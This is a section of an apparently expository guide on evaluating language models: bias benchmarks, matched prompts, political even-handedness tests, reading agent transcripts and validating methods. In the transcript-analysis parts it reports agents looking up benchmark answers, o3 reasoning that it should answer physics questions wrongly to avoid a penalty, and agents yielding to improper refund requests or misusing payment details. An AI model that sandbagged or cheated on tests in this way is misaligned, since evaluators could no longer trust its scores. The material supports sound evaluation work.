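On the ambiguous questions, these models almost never fill a gap in the evidence with a stereotype when they can choose "unknown". If a later version fell to 95%, that would be a clear warning. But these questions can no longer rank the best models, whose scores differ by hundredths of a point. The test also helps the models by offering "unknown" as an option, which a manager asking for the stronger of two candidates doesn't do. The questions have been public since 2021, so a model may have learned some of the answers in training.

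A model can score this close to zero and still lean toward stereotypes. Claude Sonnet 5 got 1.4% of the ambiguous questions wrong and had a bias score of 0.55%. If Anthropic scaled the score in the usual way, the raw score was about 0.55/1.4 = 0.39, which means the model named the person who fitted the stereotype in roughly 70% of its wrong answers. This is the same lean as in the worked example, but the model abstained even more often, which brought its score closer to zero.

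The disambiguated questions are now more informative. Claude Mythos 5.1 got one in ten of them wrong and Claude Sonnet 5 more than one in four, although the text contained the answer. Anthropic explains the slightly negative bias scores by a reluctance to confirm stereotypes, which makes the model a little more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the correct person fits one. For a user who needs to know what a document says, that answer is a mistake. *DeFrame* and *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (2026) use only the ambiguous questions, so they can't detect errors caused by this caution.

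### Matched prompts

An evaluator can check whether a model makes unequal decisions or gives unequal help by writing one request, making copies that differ in a single feature such as a name, and comparing the answers. Bertrand and Mullainathan made this method famous in 2004, when they sent employers fictitious CVs and found that the callback rate varied with the race suggested by the applicant's name.

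The made-up word-problem benchmark with the baker shows why the matching is necessary. The model scored 40 points lower on the items in African American English, but those were different questions and may have been harder. In a matched test, the evaluator would put all 100 problems into both dialects. Suppose the model then solves 85 problems in both versions and 4 in neither, 9 only in Standard American English and 2 only in African American English. The gap is (9 − 2)/100 = 7 percentage points. With *b* and *c* for the problems solved in only one version and *n* for the total, its standard error is

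√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*,

or 3.2 points. The dialect would still make a difference, but most of the original 40-point gap would have come from the questions.

Abeliuk and colleagues describe three kinds of cue, each with its own difficulty. Names and other surface markers rarely signal only one attribute. In a Chilean setting, "María Quispe" suggests both an ethnicity and a social status, so a difference in the answers reflects the combination. Dialect changes the wording, so the evaluator can hold only the meaning of the request constant, and the text has to be language that speakers actually use, not a caricature. Stated identity ("I am gay") is clear, but a direct mention of race or another protected attribute can trigger safeguards that hide how the model behaves when it has to infer the attribute.

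Controls can rule out some other explanations for an apparent bias. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with ten Chilean surnames that suggested an elite background and ten common ones. Elite surnames also tend to be unusual, so the study included ten rare surnames without elite associations, as well as copies of each application with no name. In one part of the study, Qwen 3.7 Max scored applications with elite names 2.7 points lower than nameless ones, those with common names 3.3 points lower and those with rare names 5.8 points lower. The model was apparently reacting to the presence of a name. Without the common and rare names, the result would have looked like bias against the elite.

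As with contamination detectors, a bias test may find no difference only because it was too small. Abdullah X therefore used an equivalence test, in which the evaluator sets the smallest difference that would matter before collecting the data, here 0.10 standard deviations. The result counts as evidence of equal treatment only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. If the interval includes zero but extends beyond the margin, the result is inconclusive.

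### Open-ended writing

Matched prompts can also call for free text, such as a reference letter or career advice. The difficulty is deciding what to measure. The word counts from the GPT-3 and HELM tests can't tell a hostile text from a text about hostility. Abeliuk and colleagues suggest five kinds of measure:

- the range of vocabulary and the structure of the answer
- how often it hedges ("you might perhaps ask") or asserts ("you should ask")
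- how many items from a checklist of necessary points it covers
- whether the facts in it change with the user
- any figure it recommends, such as a salary to ask for.

A difference in the salary figure or in the facts is much easier to interpret as harm than a difference in vocabulary, because a shorter answer with simpler words may be the better one. To score answers against a checklist, evaluators often use a model judge. They should remove the name or other cue before the judge reads the answer, since the judge may have the same bias as the tested model.

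Evaluators should also choose their measures in advance. If they try 20 measures at the usual 5% significance level, they can expect one false alarm even from a model that treats everyone alike. Abeliuk and colleagues used their approach to test three models on nine kinds of task with Chilean first names and surnames. The models' wording, tone and content varied systematically with the name, most consistently in employment advice.

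### Paired political requests

Political bias became a commercial concern for AI developers in July 2025, when President Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that put ideological agendas above truthfulness and accuracy (Fortune, 2025). That November, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced an automated test of whether a model responds to opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality.

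The test uses pairs of requests from opposite sides of an issue, for example one for a persuasive essay in favour of stricter gun laws and one for an essay against them. The version in the September 2026 system card has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and 9 types of task. A Claude model grades whether the tested model engaged with both requests equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused. Refusals need their own score, as abstentions do in BBQ, because a model that refuses both requests treats the two sides alike without helping anyone.

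Without a system prompt (instructions that a company adds to every conversation), Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Claude Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of the requests, down from 5.1%. Anthropic traced the improvement to requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user. On its own website, Anthropic adds an instruction to be even-handed, so the result without a system prompt is more relevant to companies that build their own products on the model.

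Using a Claude model to grade Claude models is an obvious weakness. For the original test, Anthropic also had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most on Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The graders used different standards of even-handedness, so a score of 98% means little to a reader who doesn't know the grading rule.

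Paired requests suit disputes about values, such as how to weigh liberty against security, but work badly when the evidence strongly favors one side. A model that writes equally convincing essays arguing that vaccines cause autism and that they don't is even-handed, but it misleads readers. Someone therefore has to decide before the test which topics are suitable, and that person's own politics can influence the decision.

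OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test that uses prompts modelled on realistic conversations. It starts with American English and excludes answers that draw on web search. According to a summary in the Civic Tech Field Guide, the test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with slants that range from neutral to emotionally charged. The graders look for five kinds of bias, including personal opinions, one-sided coverage and language that inflames the user. In 2025, OpenAI's models were nearly objective on neutral prompts and moderately biased on charged ones, and GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than its predecessors. Varying the slant shows when a model becomes biased, which an average over calm requests would miss. OpenAI's 30% reduction is not comparable with Anthropic's 98.3%, because the companies measured different things on different scales.

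### Do the probes predict behaviour?

A good score on sentence pairs or BBQ does not necessarily mean that a model will behave fairly in use. In 2021, in an early test of this kind of inference, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared bias in word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) with bias in the applications built on them. According to Abdullah X's summary of their work, which covered hundreds of trained models and settings, they found no reliable correlation that held from one setting to another.

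Two bias tests may disagree because they cover different stereotypes. In *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, Felkner, Lim and May (2025) ruled this out by building two tests from the same list of stereotypes, drawn from a survey of LGBTQ+ people. One test compares sentence likelihoods in the way described for CrowS-Pairs. The other uses textual entailment, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, the model must decide whether "James is queer" implies that James is a danger to children. The unbiased answer is always that the first sentence has no bearing on the second.

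They tested nine models from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families, each in its original form and in two versions trained further on news or tweets in an attempt to reduce bias. In both tests, 50% is the ideal score.

| Model | Likelihood score, original | Likelihood score, after tweets | Entailment score, original | Entailment score, after tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large Uncased | 64.1% | 43.2% | 69.4% | 65.5% |
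| GPT-2 Medium | 55.8% | 38.7% | 59.9% | 72.4% |

The training seems to have removed and even reversed the stereotypes in both models, as measured by likelihood. But when bias was measured by entailment, most of it remained in one model and it got worse in the other. Across the 18 versions of the BERT and RoBERTa models, the likelihood score explained at most 33% of the variation in any entailment score.

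The entailment test may be partly at fault. Felkner and colleagues tried eight ways of turning its results into a bias score, and these often disagreed too. One score explained more than half of the variation in the other in only 5 of the 28 possible pairs. A measure that noisy can't correlate strongly with any other measure. They also fine-tuned each model for the entailment task only once, and all the models are old and small. The experiment is therefore better evidence that one probe can't replace another than that the entailment test is more accurate.

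Abdullah X's surname study tested both the associations and the decisions of recent models. To measure association, it had each model divide 100 points among possible backgrounds for a surname, such as more and less prestigious universities. All eight models gave elite surnames more high-status points than common ones, and the difference was significant in seven. The gap ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.4 Nano to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models then scored 192 invented applications for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with only the name changing between copies.

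The decisions hardly changed. Five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, met the test for equivalence, and the results for two others were too imprecise to judge. Llama 4 Maverick, which had one of the weakest associations, was the only model with a statistically detectable advantage for elite names, and the advantage was tiny (0.095 standard deviations). Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20.

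That correlation is weak evidence by itself. With eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, and the decisions varied too little for there to be much to predict. Gemini 3.6 Flash provides more persuasive evidence. It had by far the strongest association, yet its decisions were practically equal, so a model can associate a surname with something without that association affecting its decisions. However, the applications contained four kinds of legitimate evidence, which left little room for a name to change the outcome. A surname might count for more when a model has only a short message to assess.

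The study also tested separately whether models had learned a stereotype and whether they would state it. When the models could reply that a surname alone was not enough to judge by, four of them did so every time. Gemini 3.6 Flash inferred a status for every elite surname and for no other surname. An evaluator who ran only this test would have concluded that the four models had not learned to associate elite surnames with high status, but when they had to answer, they too gave those surnames more high-status points.

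### Neutral because it can't do the task

A model can also get a low bias score because it doesn't understand the questions. Manduru and Domeniconi (2025), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, call this vacuous neutrality. They ran BBQ on nine small models with 0.5 to 5 billion parameters, and all nine had bias scores between about -15% and 15%, so the scores alone gave a developer no reason to reject any of them.

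The models differed widely in competence. On ambiguous questions, Phi-3.5-Mini scored over 90% by F1, a measure that combines how many of a model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds. The Qwen2.5 models, whose bias scores were closest to zero, scored only about 16%. A program that always picked option A would score about 17% if the right answers were evenly spread over three letters and F1 were averaged over them. Manduru and Domeniconi found that Qwen2.5-3B did mostly choose a single option.

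On questions about disability, Qwen2.5-3B chose the stereotyped group about 154 times as often as the comparison group. Its bias score could still be low because BBQ includes a negative and a non-negative version of each question, and if a model always names the same group, its answers to the two versions cancel out.

Evaluators can catch a model that is guessing by setting a minimum accuracy on the disambiguated questions before they interpret its bias score. They should also check how often the model chose each answer letter and each group. Both checks use answers the model has already given. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs have no correct answers, so evaluators can't use accuracy on them to tell careful neutrality from guessing.

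### Better models are not always less biased

Developers still need separate bias tests, because general quality did not predict low bias on every social test in a comparison of 24 reward models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared the models' scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, with their results on several social tests. Models that ranked higher on RewardBench also tended to be better at avoiding stereotypes about race (a rank correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52). The correlation was −0.37 for avoiding gender stereotypes and −0.09 for the size of the gender bias on a second dataset. With 24 models, chance alone could produce correlations of up to about 0.4 in either direction, so the gender results are not evidence that higher-ranked models are either less or more biased.

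Developers may have worked hardest on reducing bias about race and religion. Different datasets also gave conflicting results for the same bias. Of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez analysed in depth, the one that showed the least bias on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another.

Their work also shows that a scoring rule can make a model look less biased because it is worse at following context. In one comparison, the models chose between a stereotyped but coherent continuation and an irrelevant one, and the irrelevant text counted as the better choice. Four of the five models preferred the coherent text in 87% to 95% of pairs.

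### The case for cheap general probes

Felkner and colleagues give a practical reason to keep running general probes despite this evidence. Testing a model in its setting of use requires a finished application, and a company choosing among ten base models can't build ten applications to see which is fairest. It needs a test it can run the same way on all ten. General probes also let outsiders follow a developer's models over several years, as long as the method stays the same. After Anthropic updated its test software, it had to note that its older models' BBQ results had shifted slightly.

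Bias probes can also give early warning. If a new version's accuracy on ambiguous questions falls from 100% to 93%, something in training has changed, and the team can look for the cause before any customer uses the model. For this purpose, a probe only has to react to some changes that matter. It doesn't have to predict the size of a real-world harm, and a false alarm takes a few days' work.

A bad score on a bias test is a reason to investigate a model, but a good score does not show that the model is fair, because most harms remain untested.

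### Testing in the setting of use

Any claim about a particular use needs a test with that use's prompts, data and users. For example, a company that screens job applications could take several hundred real applications and make copies of each that differ only in the applicant's name, using names that suggest different groups in its region. It would run the copies through its own system, including its instructions and scoring rules, and compare the scores for each application. As controls, it would include copies without names and use several names for each group.

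The size of the difference that matters also depends on how the model is used. Suppose applicants' scores follow a bell curve and the company interviews the top 10%. If the model lowers one group's scores by 0.10 standard deviations, 8.4% of that group will get an interview, about a sixth fewer than before. With a cutoff at the top 1%, the share falls to about 0.76%, or nearly a quarter fewer. Because a small average difference can deny many people an interview when selection is strict, the company should compare interview rates as well as average scores.

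Tests in actual applications take time, and their results apply only to one system and one group of users. If the company changes its instructions or its model, it has to test again. Companies seldom publish the results, so outsiders can't check or learn from them. Felkner and colleagues recommend combining these tests with sentence likelihoods and entailment, because neither likelihood nor entailment was the better measure in every case.

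### Items that don't measure bias

Some items in bias tests are faulty, and an answer key won't expose the faults because many items have no right answer. In 2021 Blodgett and colleagues examined how researchers had built such datasets. *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* cites the flaws they and others found as a reason to prefer BBQ to earlier tests.

Three invented examples show how sentence pairs in a bias test can be flawed. "The Danish man was late because of the snow" and "The Brazilian man was late because of the traffic" differ in two ways, so a model's preference for one may have nothing to do with nationality. "The Danish man bought a lamp" and "The Brazilian man bought a lamp" differ only in nationality, but they involve no stereotype. "The Brazilian man dances well" does involve a stereotype, but it is unclear whether the stereotype harms anyone or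 which answer a fair model should prefer. Scores on a benchmark full of such pairs would be uninterpretable, however precisely they were measured.

Evaluators can audit these items much as they audit any others, but reviewers also need to judge whether each item reflects a real stereotype about the group and whether it would hurt someone. People from the group are the best judges of that. Felkner and colleagues based their tests on a survey of the community concerned, whose members also annotated the statements. The team checked the grammar and quality of every entailment item by hand.

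Stereotypes also differ between countries. Most of the well-known benchmarks use American categories, so translated versions will miss prejudices that Americans don't have. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) adapts BBQ for the Philippines and reports each category separately instead of using one average. The Chilean surnames in Abdullah X's study are another local signal that a translated American test would not contain.

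How the evaluator presents an item can matter as much as its content. In a related test of moral judgement, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that one large reward model chose the acceptable action only 39% of the time on properly matched pairs, worse than guessing. With a prompt that was clearer about what to look for, it was right 99.6% of the time. Before reporting that a model is prejudiced, evaluators should check that the result holds when the prompt is reworded.

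### When different answers are correct

Evaluators who use matched prompts usually assume that the changed feature is irrelevant, which isn't always true. A pregnant user who asks about an acne drug that causes birth defects needs a different answer from a man who asks the same question. A user who keeps kosher should get a different menu from one who doesn't. In a subtler case from Abeliuk and colleagues, a user who says they are a vice-president of strategy at a consulting firm reveals high status, but also an interest in a field that may rightly shape the reply. To separate the effect of status from that of field, an evaluator could compare people of different rank in the same field, such as the vice-president and a junior analyst.

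BBQ contains a simple form of the same problem. In some disambiguated questions, the facts in the text support the stereotyped answer, and a model that avoids that answer because it fits the stereotype is wrong.

Before seeing any answers, evaluators should decide for each item whether a personal detail ought to change the answer, and write down the expected answer for each version. They can then count unwarranted differences, such as a lower salary suggestion for a woman with the same CV as a man, and missing differences, such as the same drug advice for a pregnant user when it should change. Both counts are needed because a model that ignored every personal detail would make no errors of the first kind but could still give advice that injures someone. Where experts disagree about whether a detail is relevant, as they do about the use of race in some medical formulas, evaluators can report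 those items separately and leave them out of the total.

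## Reading outputs and transcripts

A bias probe or a contamination detector finds only the kind of fault it was built to find. Evaluators find other faults by reading the model's answers next to the grader's verdicts or, for agents, by reading whole transcripts, which can fill dozens of pages for a single run.

### What a score leaves out

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sorts the problems that evaluators have found in transcripts into three groups, according to the conclusion they undermine. Some problems inflate or deflate the score, which makes it a poor measure of the agent's ability. Others mean that a real ability won't be much use in practice, for instance because every agent gets stuck on the same pop-up windows. The rest concern safety, since an agent can do something harmful and still get the right result.

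Scores are too high when agents look up the answers. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) analysed 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents found the benchmark's answers online in eight cases. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the same behaviour on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. GPT-5 used published solutions three times and o3 once, while nine other models never did.

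An agent's score understates its ability when something else stops it from completing tasks. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested nine models on 71 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. Its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that in about 30% of one model's attempts, 95% of its messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model typically entered these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The grader recorded failures, so the score did not show whether the model could have solved those tasks. Missing software can also lower scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which installing missing Python packages raised performance on a hacking benchmark by 10%.

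Harmful steps don't always lower an agent's score. An agent that books the right flight without asking for the confirmation its instructions require gets full marks. Failures with the same score can also differ greatly in how much harm they do. Kapoor and colleagues note that web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. In their own transcripts, they found agents that booked flights with the wrong card.

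Reading can also reveal the evaluator's own mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues had finished an expensive set of runs on τ-Bench, a customer service benchmark, when their analysis showed that the agent software's prompt included tasks from the benchmark as worked examples. They threw out all the results from that software. A search of the models' training data would not have found this leak, because the models received the examples in the prompt during the test.

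### The procedure

A full reading has seven steps. They closely resemble the procedure in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), which is based on the practice of several testing organisations.

1. Decide what question the reading should answer.
2. Choose transcripts, at random to estimate a rate and by their features to find rare events.
3. Read them and take notes without fixed categories.
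4. Group the notes into categories, and define each one in a written codebook.
5. Have a second person code a share of the transcripts independently.
6. Build a scanner, which is a program that applies the codebook to the remaining transcripts.
7. Compare the scanner's verdicts with those of people who have read the same transcripts, and count its misses and false alarms.

How much evidence an evaluator needs depends on the question being asked. One confirmed case is enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases, and the main risk is overlooking it. To estimate how much looked-up answers raised a score, the evaluator needs to know how often this happened, so false alarms matter as much as misses. The question also determines what the reader needs to see. To tell whether an agent broke the rules, for example, the reader needs all of its instructions.

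For a targeted sample, Dubois and colleagues suggest runs that hit a token limit or a tool error, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Simple counts help find such transcripts. UK AISI plotted the length of every transcript and found that one model had a cluster at about 800 messages, which turned out to be the refusals. Evaluators can't use a targeted sample to estimate how common a problem is, because they chose the transcripts for looking suspicious.

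### What a clean sample rules out

If a share *p* of all transcripts contains a certain fault, the chance that *n* random ones contain none is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a problem affects 1% of transcripts, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no affected transcripts is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 4.9%. By the usual 5% standard, a rate of about 1% is therefore still plausible after 300 clean transcripts. At a rate of 0.5%, the chance of a clean sample is 22%. The highest plausible rate after *n* clean transcripts is approximately 3/*n*. Among the 6,390 transcripts in UK AISI's study, a rate of 1% would mean about 64 affected runs.

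Readers also miss some cases. If they notice only a share *s* of them, the limit rises to 3/(*sn*), so for 300 transcripts that appear clean, the limit is 2% if readers catch half the cases. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) uses this calculation to plan its samples. Ruling out a rate of 5% takes about 75 transcripts if people catch 80% of the cases, and about 120 if a scanner catches half.

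These formulas assume that the transcripts are independent. Suppose the 300 transcripts are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the fault is a missing tool that affects every attempt at a task. The evaluator has then checked only 30 tasks for the fault, and nearly 10% of all tasks could still have it. They would learn much more by reading one attempt at each of 300 tasks.

### From notes to a codebook

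In the first round of reading, the reader writes down what happened and at which message, including anything odd that has no obvious connection to the question. The reader creates categories later, because someone who starts with a list tends to find what is on it. UK AISI's team wrote afterwards that they should have used a stricter protocol for this stage that recorded whether each feature was present or absent in every transcript.

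Dubois and colleagues show how a codebook develops. They read transcripts from Cybench because the scores were unexpectedly low, and noticed agents calling steps "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. They first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but this missed many refusals because models refuse in many ways. They then defined four codes.

| Code | Definition |
|---|---|
| No refusal | The agent makes a serious attempt |
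| Partial refusal | The agent refuses at some point but still makes real progress |
| Indirect refusal | The agent avoids the task without openly refusing |
| Critical refusal | The agent keeps refusing and never attempts the task |

The second reader should code their share without seeing the first reader's codes, and the two can then calculate an agreement coefficient such as Cohen's kappa. A random share will contain too few examples of rare categories. If 2% of transcripts contain a refusal, 50 random transcripts will include about one, so the evaluator should add some that the first reader coded as refusals and some near misses. As in a rating pilot, disagreements show which definitions need revising.

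### Building a scanner

Most scanners are model judges with the codebook in their prompt. Dubois and colleagues found that the scanning model sometimes carried on with the agent's task instead of grading the transcript, so the prompt has to mark clearly where the transcript begins and ends. Scanners also report things that are not in the transcript, and these errors are easier to catch if scanners must cite message numbers. CAISI (2025) has three models read each transcript, give a justification and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. It counts a detection if the average rating is at least 5.

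UK AISI got more reliable results by scanning one message at a time than by giving the scanner the whole transcript. Scanning single messages works for finding a phrase or a single tool error, but it wouldn't work for a partial refusal, because the scanner has to see both the refusal and the later progress.

Dubois and colleagues' scanner detected refusals with an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1 when compared with hand-labelled transcripts, so it made hardly any misses or false alarms. It also chose the right one of the four codes 99% of the time. But a single researcher labelled the transcripts, and the score measures only agreement with those labels. When the team reviewed the results, they noticed that some models gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable, and they had to add this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal.

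Mohl and colleagues used scanners for a harder task, finding flaws in benchmarks from transcripts alone. They used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for four kinds of flaw, and people graded 742 of the results on five benchmarks. In the table, "found" is the estimated share of real cases that the scanner flagged, and "confirmed" is the share of its flags that people agreed with.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4: found | GPT-5.4: confirmed | Sonnet 4.6: found | Sonnet 4.6: confirmed |
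|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could get at the answer | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| Answer easy to guess | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| Broken or missing tool | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

Many of the false alarms arose because the scanner lacked context about the benchmark's purpose. On CORE-Bench, setting up the software is part of the task, but GPT-5.4 often reported setup difficulties as broken tools. On a successor to τ-Bench, it flagged a simulated customer's ordinary reply about an order as a leaked answer. The scanners also led people to real flaws. In some CORE-Bench tasks, the agent could read the answer in the code it was supposed to run, and in another task, the grader rejected "light blue" because the key said "blue".

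Some of these figures are very uncertain. The row on tools is based on only ten confirmed cases, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's 74% runs from 42% to 100%. The graders could also see the scanners' verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with those verdicts. Mohl and colleagues did little to optimise the prompts, so a scanner built for one benchmark could do considerably better.

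### Counting what the scanner missed

Many evaluators check only the transcripts that a scanner flags. That measures false alarms but not misses. Suppose a scanner flags 500 of 10,000 transcripts. People read 100 of the flagged ones and confirm 40, then read 100 of the 9,500 unflagged ones and find 1 real case. The estimates are

500 × 40/100 = 200 flagged cases and 9,500 × 1/100 = 95 missed cases.

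The overall rate is therefore about 3%, and the scanner found 200 of 295 cases, or 68%. An evaluator who had read only the flagged transcripts would have estimated the rate at 2%. The number of missed cases is the least certain part of the estimate, with a standard error of about 95, so reading another 100 unflagged transcripts would improve the estimate more than another 100 flagged ones.

### Correcting scores after reading

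Before correcting a score, the evaluator should count each category separately for successes and failures. If a reader finds shortcuts in 30 of 1,000 runs, but 24 of those runs failed, the shortcuts can have raised the score by at most 0.6 percentage points. The separate counts also help the evaluator avoid blaming failures on something that is just as common in successes. Kapoor and colleagues found obstacles such as crashed browsers or unavailable files in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, but an agent can meet an obstacle and fail for some other reason.

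Kirgis and colleagues made a much larger correction to τ-Bench Airline, whose 50 tasks test whether an agent can help a simulated airline customer while following a written policy. They looked at 13 models' pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on a task has a pass^5 of 33%. The researchers started with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. They then used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether each failure was the agent's fault, and people checked every task.

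Reviewers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing all 25 raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original score had understated the agents' performance by nearly half.

The two averages imply that the agents' pass^5 on the 25 faulty tasks was only about 1.6%. Dropping any 25 tasks that agents almost never pass would have doubled the score, even if the tasks were sound but very hard, so the correction depends entirely on whether the readers were right about the faults. There is good independent evidence that they mostly were. A team at Amazon had separately found 24 faulty tasks, 20 of which were the same, and the two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks (a kappa of 0.64). If the five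 tasks that only Kirgis and colleagues rejected were sound, putting them back would give a score of about 34%, still far above 20.8%.

The model judges could not have made this correction alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged nine that people considered sound, and GPT-5 found 23 and wrongly flagged 12. Both looked only at failed runs, so they could miss faults that had let agents pass, as could the audits of coding benchmarks that started from failures.

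The transcripts also showed a difference between models that did not show up in the corrected score. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

Corrections for shortcuts can be much smaller. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 originally gave a score of 74.72% on BrowseComp, which tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. A better detector then found nine unintended solutions that the first one had missed. Anthropic marked them as wrong, which lowered the score to 74.01%. The same kind of correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

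Marking these solutions as wrong may slightly underestimate an agent's ability, because an agent that finds a shortcut might also have solved the problem without it. In a version of the test where several agents work together, the detector flagged 11 solutions. When Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and re-ran those problems, the agents still got 5 right. Re-running takes more compute, but it measures what the agents can do without the shortcut.

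### Is it worth the cost?

At ten minutes each, 300 transcripts would take one person 50 hours to read, and many transcripts need longer. CAISI warns that reading everything by hand can be prohibitively slow, while spot checks can miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. Scanners are cheaper, but UK AISI still paid about £30 to scan 90 transcripts for one statement. At that price, scanning all 6,390 transcripts would have cost about £2,100 per statement, though the 90 were unusually long because the agents had used up their token budgets.

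Kirgis and colleagues argue that an evaluator with a fixed budget learns more from reading a few transcripts closely than from extra test runs, and their own study supports this. Running τ-Bench Airline ten more times would have made the 20.8% estimate more precise, but the benchmark would still have contained the same 25 faulty tasks. The argument is weaker for a benchmark that someone has already audited carefully, where reading a few dozen transcripts may be enough to check that nothing has broken.

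### Readers who see what they expect

Someone who believes that a model cheats will find suspicious steps in its transcripts. Evaluators should therefore hide the model's name and shuffle the order, as with human ratings. They should also hide the grader's verdict where the question allows it, and keep the scanner's output from anyone whose labels will test the scanner. Readers will still disagree, because some cases are matters of judgement. Mohl and colleagues' graders often disagreed, reasonably, about whether something was a flaw.

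Choosing what to read can introduce a bias that blinding doesn't remove, because evaluators tend to investigate disappointing results. Dubois and colleagues started reading because scores were low, and Kirgis and colleagues started from tasks that agents failed. Both found real problems. But starting from failures, as with item audits, mostly turns up reasons to raise the score, and it can favour the model whose failures are read most closely. Evaluators can avoid this by reading equal numbers of successes and failures, and the same number for every model.

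### Reasoning that leaves no trace

Many transcripts include the model's written reasoning, which can be revealing. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which o3 wrote that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid being penalised for doing too well. But written reasoning may leave out what determined the answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right option was always A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions and wrote plausible justifications that never mentioned the pattern.

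Mohl and colleagues ran into a related problem when they planted flaws to develop their scanners. In one set of runs, every agent had access to the correct solution, but the transcripts rarely showed this clearly. Many agents simply did the task, and some wrote their own solution and failed. When the team told agents to reveal that they had the answer, the scanners almost always detected it. A scanner that does well on such obvious cases may still miss less obvious ones.

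Use of information remembered from training is even harder to detect. In one hacking task, an agent used a secret key that it had not found anywhere in the test environment, apparently remembering it from training. Two scanners and a human grader rated this as only a possible flaw, since an expert might legitimately know such a thing too. Evaluators can trust the record of an agent's actions, such as the files it opened and the pages it visited, more than its explanations. If they suspect a shortcut and can remove it, rerunning the task without it provides better evidence than either.

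## Validating the evaluation methods themselves

Rerunning a task after removing a suspected shortcut tests one explanation of one score. Evaluators also need evidence that their methods work in general, since a contamination detector or a model judge can make the same mistake on every run.

Psychologists had this problem long before AI researchers did. Nobody can observe a trait such as anxiety directly, so a psychologist can't compare a questionnaire's results with the true values. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed construct validity as a way around this. A construct is a quantity in a theory, and a test of it gains support when the scores vary as the theory predicts. For example, an anxiety questionnaire should give higher scores just before an exam than a week after it. If it doesn't, either the questionnaire or the theory is wrong, and it takes more evidence to tell which.

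Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied the idea to AI in 2021. They pointed out that computer systems often estimate things nobody can observe, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, and that some of the harm these systems do comes from a mismatch between those things and how designers measure them. Salaudeen and colleagues extended the approach to AI evaluation in 2025, starting from the claim someone wants to make and working out what evidence it would need.

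Starting from the claim matters because the same method can be valid for one claim and not for another. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a hacking test that stops agents after a fixed number of tokens. The score may be too low if the claim is about how well a model can hack, but it is right if the claim is only about how well the model hacks within that limit. It would then remain open whether the result also holds for attackers who can use more tokens.

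### How often benchmark makers offer evidence

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About a third compared the benchmark with others that measured the same phenomenon. Authors could meet the standard for evidence merely by suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better.

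The team checked the review's reliability by having 46 randomly chosen papers reviewed twice. Agreement averaged 0.52 over 30 questions on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but assumes that chance agreement is one divided by the number of possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, a kappa of 0.52 means that two reviewers gave the same answer 76% of the time.

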